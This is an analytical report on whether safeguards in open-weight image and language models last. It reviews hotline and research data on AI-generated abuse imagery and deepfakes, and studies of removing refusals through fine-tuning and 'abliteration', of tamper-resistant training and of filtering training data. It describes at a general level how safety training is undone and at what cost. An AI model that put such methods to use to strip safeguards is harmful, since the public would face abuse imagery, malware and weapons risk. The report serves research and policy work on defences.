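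The Apache 2.0 licence lets people freely modify and redistribute the smallest FLUX.2 models, which have 4 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs says that its small models had the fewest vulnerabilities, and it expects people to run them at home more than its larger ones. They should also take the least computing power to retrain, since FLUX.2 [dev] has eight times as many parameters.

FLUX.2's developers advertise that it can reproduce a person or object from reference pictures without fine-tuning, so a single add-on that restored explicit content would work with anyone's photographs.

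### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack and a failed one provide different kinds of evidence. Let D be the true cost of undoing a safety measure, which is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

D = min over all attacks a of cost(a)

If one attack succeeds for $10, D is at most $10. If an attack fails after $10, that attack costs more than $10, but D could still be $2 if someone thinks of a better method. A laboratory result such as GIFT's is therefore a lower bound on one attacker's effort with one set of pictures and one way of training, not on durability. UCE, for example, looked durable against harmless pictures of celebrities but not against explicit ones.

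Researchers could make failed attacks more informative by continuing until the defence breaks. GIFT's result for Van Gogh looks worse than its result for explicit content, but it is more useful because it shows when the block stopped being complete. The test on explicit content stopped at 2,500 steps with the defence still working, so the breaking point could be 3,000 steps or 3 million.

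## What reports of harm can show

Experiments on filtering and erasure measure what people could make a model do, while hotlines, police forces and a few researchers have recorded some actual misuse. AI-generated sexual abuse imagery has almost certainly become more common since 2023, but most of these records don't include which model made an image, so they are a poor way to judge any particular safeguard.

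### 4,700 reports, then 1.5 million

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. Most reports come from technology companies, because US law requires them to report any child sexual abuse material they find. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

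Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing investigators could act on. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and does not mention Amazon. The increase over 2024 was therefore 22-fold with Amazon's reports and sixfold without them, and even the lower total covers very different things.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
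|---|---|
| AI involved, but unclear how | over 200,000 |
| Using AI to alter or engage with a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, as Thiel did in LAION-5B | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |

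Many people would probably take the whole series to mean the fifth row, which accounts for about 2% of it.

Reporting habits also changed. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) reports that NCMEC attributes much of the early-2025 rise in several kinds of report to the REPORT Act, which widened companies' duty to report from 2024. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, notes that reports of all kinds fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began bundling reports of the same viral content. AI-related reports rose fourteenfold in 2024 while the total fell, but neither change directly measures abuse.

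NCMEC's CyberTipline probably misses most use of open-weight models. Running Stable Diffusion at home leads to no report unless the user later shares the pictures through a service that detects them. Even then, companies often fail to recognise the pictures as AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000.

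### Thirteen videos, then 3,443

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts criminal material that its analysts find or the public reports to it. An IWF report usually concerns one webpage, which may hold many pictures. The table covers only AI-generated images that look like photographs, which UK law treats the same way as real abuse photographs. It combines figures from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* with press reports for 2026. The number of stills for 2024 is the total minus the videos.

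| Realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 42 | 193 | 491 | not available |
| Still images | not available | about 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | not available | 13 | 3,443 | not available |
| Images and videos together | not available | 7,063 | 8,029 | not available |

In January 2026, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) announced a 26,362% rise in AI videos. It had counted 3,440 at that point:

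(3,440 − 13) / 13 × 100 ≈ 26,362%

With such a small starting number, a few extra videos would change the percentage rise a lot. If analysts had found another 13 videos in 2024, which could all have been on one webpage, the rise would have been about 13,100%. According to The Japan Times (2025), the IWF found two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, an even larger rise of 64,200%.

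Comparing the two halves of 2025 is more useful. Subtracting the 1,286 videos from the first half leaves about 2,160 for the second, an increase of roughly two-thirds, which is still fast growth.

Meanwhile the number of still images fell by about 35%. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that images and videos together rose by only 14%. Accurate IWF figures for 2025 can therefore give opposite impressions, depending on which ones are quoted.

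*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) points out that the 6,310 items found in the first half of 2026 were all stills. The 2025 total, including videos, was 8,029. The news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) added to the confusion by stating that the volume of AI-generated material had passed the 2025 total. If the IWF keeps finding stills at the same rate, it will find about 12,600 this year, which would also be well above the 2024 figure.

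### Growth or more searching?

A hotline's count depends on more than the number of images people make:

recorded images = images made × share posted where analysts can look × share they find × share they recognise as AI-generated

If offenders make 50% more images and analysts find twice as large a share of them, the count triples. The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests so. As images become more realistic, analysts may mistake more of them for photographs, which would lower the count.

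Some signs of growth don't depend on where IWF analysts search. Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, told the IWF that the number of callers who described using AI to view or create such images had doubled in a year. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports on a service that lets children ask to have sexual images of themselves removed. The service's analysts confirmed more manipulated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Both figures depend on people's willingness to come forward, and the second includes pictures altered without AI.

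The rise in video is probably mostly real. Several developers released open-weight video models in 2025, and IWF analysts say they saw offenders move from stills to video. That shift could also explain the year's fall in stills, but the IWF does not record such moves, so it remains the analysts' impression. AI-generated images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year.

Police cases cover fewer people in more detail. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation with 273 suspects and 25 arrests. According to heise online's *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn*, the main suspect made abuse images with AI and ran a platform where people could view them after a token payment. One person who knows how to use the software may therefore supply hundreds of people without that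 skill.

The case doesn't show how common such offences are, because the investigation centred on one platform. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* quotes Europol as saying that a lack of national laws made the work "exceptionally challenging". As more countries pass such laws, arrests may rise even if offending doesn't.

### Which models people used

The IWF does not break down its counts by model, but its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders. Analysts saw members of some dark-web forums warn each other that company-run services such as Grok Imagine might trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use one. These offenders are unusually concerned about anonymity, so others may behave differently. The 30,000 attempts in NCMEC's figures suggest that many people do use company-run services.

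*From Celebrities to Anyone*, published in June 2026, comes closest to a count by model. Its researchers collected 3,661 threads, covering 27 January to 8 March 2026, from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people asked others to make sexual images. After using classifiers to filter the 49,874 images and videos, they treated 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as sexual deepfakes.

The researchers identified the models with Hive, a commercial detector that ranks the most likely sources of an image. They attributed each image to the top-ranked model. For videos, they checked five random frames and used the majority result. They left out 2,363 photographs that someone had altered to undress the person, because Hive often mistakes those for real photographs.

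Stable Diffusion and SDXL together made 42.4% of the remaining images, and Flux made 15.3%. Wan made 66.5% of the videos overall, with 61.0% of those showing celebrities and 70.7% of those showing other people. SDXL made 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the others, a difference the researchers attribute to the many SDXL add-ons for particular celebrities.

The decimals overstate how certain these shares are. The study cites evidence that Hive is good at telling AI images from real ones, but does not test how well Hive identifies which model made an image. The study also groups every version of Stable Diffusion except SDXL together, so it cannot show how unfiltered version 1 compares with filtered versions 2 and 3, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

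The study also found 16,876 requests for deepfakes, three-quarters of them of people who weren't celebrities. The researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to a reply, but the share that received one is probably higher because the matching relied mostly on face recognition. Sixty-one regular posters made a fifth of all the deepfakes, and one of them posted 780.

Most people who asked for an image seem to have lacked the skill to make one, and many apparently left without one. The need for skill and effort limited abuse even though free models and tutorials were available. A safeguard that stopped those 61 people would have prevented thousands of images, but they are the people most able to get around it.

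Deleting models from their original host had only a limited effect on this group. Nearly all the explicit models that members linked to were on a single archive site. Of the models the researchers found there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download.

### Grok, a closed model with weak controls

From late December 2025, people used Grok's image editor to undress strangers in photographs. The editor ran only on xAI's servers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

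That is an average of about 11,400 an hour, more than the 7,751 that others reported for the peak hour. The two counts must have used different definitions or covered different sets of images, so the scale is known only roughly. Even so, Grok's 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days were almost three times the IWF's count of AI-generated CSAM for all of 2025. "Sexualised" is a broader category than CSAM, but the gap also suggests that hotlines count only a small share of what people make.

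In early January, X, the social network where much of this took place, limited the tool to paying users. About a week later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) mentioned the restrictions alongside the IWF's video figures. By then Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Reporters found that Grok's separate app would still undress people in photographs.

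The companies took about three weeks to impose incomplete restrictions, though they could have switched off the editor in minutes. Alibaba cannot switch off the copies of Wan that people have already downloaded. But few people would have learned to run a model at home just to undress a stranger in a photo, and with Grok they could do it from an app they already used. A closed model with weak controls can therefore do more harm in two weeks than an open-weight model that takes some skill to run.

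The 4chan study would have missed most of this, because it began collecting posts nearly two weeks after X's second round of restrictions and did not attribute undressed photographs to any model. Its finding that open-weight models dominate applies only to one forum and to the kinds of images it could trace to a model.

### Judging a safeguard by these figures

The IWF's figures can't show whether Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people reduced abuse, because they can't separate the ban's effect from those of new video models, changes in searching, or anything else that happened in the same months. The IWF found 35% fewer AI stills in 2025, but crediting the ban with that drop would, by the same reasoning, mean blaming it for the surge in videos and concluding that it had stopped working by 2026.

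None of these series has a comparison group like Snow's two sets of water customers. An equivalent comparison would need the number of abusive images per user for two similar models, only one of which had the safeguard. Only the 4chan study counts images by model, and nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model at home.

A model's share of abusive images can also overstate the harm its release caused. If Alibaba had never released Wan, some of its users would have used HunyuanVideo instead. Withholding Wan could therefore have prevented at most roughly 66.5% of the abusive images in that sample, and possibly much less.

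Private use also makes trends hard to interpret. In May 2026, the month the US takedown requirement for websites came into force, 4chan closed the section that the researchers had studied. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that more than 36,000 posts on the forum's technology board mentioned AI image-making between 20 May and 8 September, with a rise in late June and a spike in early August. Many of the posts were harmless, but some users wanted to learn to make sexual deepfakes on their own computers. If they succeeded and kept the results to themselves, every public count would show an improvement even though people were still making deepfakes.

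Investigators could collect better evidence from the devices they already seize. *Harm without limits* notes that an image file sometimes records the model and LoRAs used to make it, though people can remove this information. *Operation Cumberland* (Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce, 2025) reports that police seized 173 electronic devices in that case. If police forces routinely published which base models and add-ons they found on such devices, researchers would have a first count of private use by model, although it would cover only people the police had caught.

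## Language models: experiments and the public record

Refusal training in language models has been cheap to remove since researchers first tried. Removing it cost between a few cents and a couple of hundred dollars in 2023, and about $4,400 in 2026 for one of the strongest open-weight models. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data has proved much more durable in laboratory experiments. But when the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model kept most of its hacking ability.

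### Removing refusals

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 was vulnerable too. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction datasets also made both models more compliant with harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. A likely reason is that such datasets consist almost entirely of helpful answers,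 with hardly any refusals.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites two other early results. One team used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) then found out why this is so easy, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In all 13 open-weight chat models they studied, refusal depended largely on how far that point lay along one direction. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers cancelled this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added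 it. Removing refusals this way, which hobbyists call "abliteration", takes very little data and no examples of harmful answers.

Refusals are still easy to remove from much newer models. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can write working exploits (programs that use flaws in other software). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their success rate at getting past the safeguards in simulated trials ranged from 64% with a simple cover story in the prompt to 100% with refusals removed from the weights.

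*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic removed a language model's safety training using about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered model refused between 2 and 12% and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, nearly three-quarters less.

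Vonk notes that Anthropic keeps its own weights private and competes with GLM-5.3, so the report suits its commercial interests. But other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, which is good evidence that removing the refusals is practical. The $4,400 cost is over 20 times the early figure for a 70-billion-parameter model, probably because GLM-5.3 is much larger. Running GLM-5.3 also requires data-centre hardware, and anyone who can afford that can probably afford to remove the refusals.

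Some models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone tries to remove their safety training. British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

### The dispute over tamper-resistant training

Several groups have tried to train language models so that fine-tuning cannot easily undo their safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Like meta-unlearning for image models, TAR simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, it minimises

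E_a[ L_harm(a(θ)) ] + λ L_useful(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and a(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack a. L_harm is low if the attacked model still does badly at harmful tasks, and L_useful is low if the unattacked model does well at ordinary ones. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

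Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) disputed this kind of result in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated attacks that TAR and a similar method had apparently survived, and found that small changes, such as shuffling the training examples or altering the set-up, could break the protection. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, and could undo the strongest within 16 steps.

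The two sides differ partly over what a defence has to survive. TAR's developers tested many attacks and reported how well the defence did against them. Their critics looked for any attack that worked, which is closer to what a determined person would do. A defence that holds in most tests can still be cheap to defeat. If only one fine-tuning set-up in ten defeats the defence, a person who tries 22 of them has a 90% chance of success, and at $5 each the total is $110.

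O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They described it as computationally demanding and delicate, and cited both of these critical studies as evidence that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and one of those studies, so their judgment is not fully independent. Still, the published attacks are hard to dispute, and by mid-2025 the evidence was against safeguards added after pretraining.

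### Deep Ignorance: removing the knowledge beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from ever learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they measured this knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote on related but harmless topics.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a word search for key terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subject. Any training document with fewer than two of those terms stays in, which clears more than 91% of the text. A small classifier, which they trained on about 198,000 examples, then checks the rest and discards whatever it scores as too risky. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that the word search catches, including harmless ones.

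Filtering the data took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At $2.60 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $7,500 to $10,000. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model. For another, they used the strict filter throughout, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a third, they used the strict filter in the main stage and the two-stage filter only for the last 50 billion tokens, when developers typically add more specialised text.

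A test-taker who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of the test with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on which answer it rates as most probable.

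On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension outside biology. The main rival method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing, and it did about as well at this point.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 biology documents, going through the set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice with LoRA and twice adjusting every weight. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after pretraining had. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no dangerous content quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden topics.

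Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. At the same rental prices, that is roughly $90 to $120.

| Attempt | Computing | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Under $0.20 | 10 examples | Complied with nearly any harmful instruction |
| Llama 2, early result | About an hour on a consumer card | 100 examples | Complied with nearly every prompt it had refused |
| 70-billion-parameter model, early result | Under $200 | Not given | Lost most of its safety training |
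| GLM-5.3, 2026 | $4,400, or $1,200 with practice | Not given | Refused 2 to 12% of harmful requests |
| Filtered Deep Ignorance models, 2025 | About $100 | 24,453 documents | Resisted to the end of the test |

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and they hope the difficulty of finding suitable text will be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. That looks high for a collection like this one, which includes published biology papers, and part of the $200,000 paid for exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. Truly dangerous information would be harder to find and takes an expert to recognise, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

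### What filtering did not prevent

Filtering failed as a defence when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, since they could still read and reason. Models with circuit breaking often could not use the abstract, so combining the two defences protected against more attacks than either alone. But no model, even with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

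O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for questions about single facts, but it is weaker when the model can search the literature, read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together, because few people without training could do the same.

Besides filtering the training data, they added false biology to it, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one that lacked the information. This did not work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because familiarity with biological language made the models better at guessing.

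Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as compliance with harmful requests or rudeness, which requires no special facts.

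These models were also small, and the researchers had not trained them as chatbots. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The researchers used the strongest attacks they could devise, but they acknowledge that others would probably devise stronger ones.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that people would remove its refusals and tested what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They removed the refusals and also trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They trained it on relevant biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on security puzzles in a programming environment.

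The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

This is a more useful test than counting refusals because it includes both steps a serious attacker would take, and the browser tests for the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found when they put the information in the prompt. But the result depends on which other models are available. If a model adds little risk in August 2025, that is because other models are already about as dangerous, and a series of such releases can raise the overall risk substantially. OpenAI's researchers also had more skill and computing power than almost any attacker, but future attackers will have better methods to use on the same weights.

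### Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering hacking material

In October 2026 Moonshot published a before-and-after measurement of filtering on a leading open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi website describes the model, K3.1 Pro, as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this extra training, although Moonshot had not tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

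Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, the program and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to take control of the program with the program's normal protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
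|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with hacking material removed | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, but removing the hacking material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain evidently came from training that was not specifically about security.

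The reduction is also small when measured in attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, the filtered model, which solves 81% of them in three attempts, would succeed about 42% of the time on each attempt. It would reach 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth, which is higher than the unfiltered model's score with three. In reality, some tasks are harder than others, and the filtered model may never solve a few of them, however many attempts it gets.

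Filtering worked much less well here than in *Deep Ignorance*, for at least two possible reasons. Finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and fixing them, so a developer can't remove hacking ability without also making the model much less useful to programmers. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training. Kimi K3 was already public and could solve a third of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro started with much of the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

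According to Maier, Moonshot aimed not to release open weights that could do more than any model already available, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company did not claim to have made the model harmless, and given its aim, it may have wanted no more than the 9.5-point cut.

Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Stokel-Walker reports that by 11 November someone on Hugging Face was advertising an "unrestricted" version. An advertisement doesn't show how well the modification worked, but a short delay would match what happened to other models. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until about 28 August. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a start-up launched a version without refusals on 31 August, for customers who found mainstream models too cautious about security work. The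 start-up said its model would still not write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm.

Removing refusals from K3.1 Pro doesn't restore the missing 9.5 points. Someone would have to train a model of nearly three trillion parameters on security tasks, which takes far more hardware and skill than removing refusals does. There is also little reason to do so when anyone can download DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%. As with Stable Diffusion 2, if nobody restores the ability, that won't show that it was hard to restore.

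### How many modified models there are

Four counts of modified language models on Hugging Face give quite different totals.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | To 2025 | Repositories with keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
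| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | The same | Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as uncensored or stripped of refusals | Over 6,500 |

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes between models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed and repackaged copies of those models. The originals make up less than a third of its total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted models with "roleplay" in their names, but that word doesn't prove that anyone removed a model's refusals. 10a Labs sorted its results with a language model, which rejected 30% of the candidates as false matches, but no person checked its decisions. The apparent fall from early 2026 to July is therefore not evidence that people were making fewer such models.

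*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The originals, copies and merged models that 10a Labs found make up just under half a percent of them. About 41% of the entries 10a Labs found have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models of that size can run on a good laptop and are far less capable than GLM-5.3.

Downloads are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports an average of 15,461 per model, which implies about 179 million in all. But Hugging Face counts a download each time a program fetches the model onto a fresh machine, and a few popular models raise the average. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. The total therefore reflects the convenience of a few models more than the number of people who wanted one.

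*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested whether the labels were accurate. The 20 modified models it sampled complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Small models lost their refusals as thoroughly as large ones. People who download these models therefore generally get a model that matches its label.

### One command, many copies

The skill needed to remove refusals fell sharply in late 2025. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the process once took time and deep expertise but became far more accessible within months. According to 10a Labs, a person previously needed a working knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025 a free tool made it possible with a single typed command, and 132 of that month's new models were made with it.

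Output rose from about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool can't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new models in early 2026, but the roughly 155 a month made in other ways were still well above the earlier average. Newer base models and growing interest were probably increasing production anyway.

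Most of these makers (61%) published only one model, but copying is far more concentrated. 10a Labs found that other users make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original so that it will run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Some copiers take public requests and convert models of all kinds, so they may give little thought to what a particular model is for.

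10a Labs concludes that deleting an original does little to reduce supply, because copies remain on other accounts and sites. This is plausible, but 10a Labs did not measure how many deleted models people could still get. One of the three large accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, along with 936 copies. Checking how many of those models were still available elsewhere would have been a good test. The concentration of copies in a few accounts also suggests that a host could reduce supply more by acting on those accounts than by pursuing a thousand makers, although the accounts also carry many harmless models.

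Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to write malicious code or break into systems, and in early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same developer's other modified models were still on the site a month later, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the developer said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and not the others. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but both criminals and security staff testing their own company's defences can use a model without refusals.

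Software built on these models gives some idea of what people do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as openly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began around the time a different program made it easy to install and run a model at home, months before the one-command tool appeared. For developers, convenient access seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

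There is much less evidence of harm. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert considers this an argument against banning open-weight models. It is some evidence that the danger was not immediate, but a month is a short time for an attack to be carried out, discovered and traced to a particular model. An attacker who runs the model on private hardware leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

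## What carries over from image models to language models

The history of open-weight image models suggests six predictions about open-weight language models. Three match what has happened so far, and there is little evidence yet on the rest. Nobody wrote these predictions down in 2022, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Prediction from image models | What has happened with language models | Match |
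|---|---|---|
| Users remove separate checkers and trained-in refusals within days | People posted versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals within days of its release | Good |
| A missing ability lasts longer than a suppressed one, in proportion to the training needed to restore it | The *Deep Ignorance* filter withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as suppression did | Good on "longer", unknown on "in proportion" |
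| A few makers serve many users | Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted | Good |
| Users move to the least restricted model of similar quality | Some prefer to jailbreak a better closed model | Unclear |
| Developers loosen filters that hurt ordinary use | No known case | Untested |
| Removing models from a host moves part of their use elsewhere | Hugging Face has removed some models, but nobody has traced the copies | Untested |

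Refusals in language models are, if anything, easier to remove than erased concepts in image models, because hobbyists can do it without any fine-tuning.

Image models needed more training to learn broader missing abilities, from 200 pictures for one cartoon character to two million training examples for people in general. The biology filter is a single case, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training before its protection failed, so nobody can place it on a similar scale.

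The number of people who make modified models for everyone else depends on how much the modification costs. Only a handful of people could have produced the image models Pony or Chroma. More than a thousand people have removed refusals from language models since doing so became a one-line command, and the work is now most concentrated among those who compress the modified models to run on home computers.

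Users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could return to version 1 and lose almost nothing, but people who want unrestricted text have to weigh that freedom against quality. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that closed models held the top eight places on one leading ranking, though open models trailed by only a few months. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed about generating text mostly chose quality and jailbroke a company's model.

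Stability AI loosened its filter because the strict version had spoiled pictures of people. The two best-documented language filters don't seem to have caused similar problems. The biology filter did not harm the model's general abilities, and according to the launch post on Kimi's website, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Some security staff complain about refusals, but a start-up already sells them a model that doesn't refuse, which reduces the pressure on the original developers.

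### Differences that should help safeguards last

Sexual images are among the most common things people want from an image model, but hardly anyone wants to build a biological weapon. Demand for sexual images drove nearly all the work that undid the image filters. Volunteers tagged pictures, subscribers and donors paid for computing time, and hosting sites shared the results openly. Someone restoring weapons knowledge to a language model would have to work in secret, without most of that help. A biology filter should therefore last longer than one would expect from the computing cost alone.

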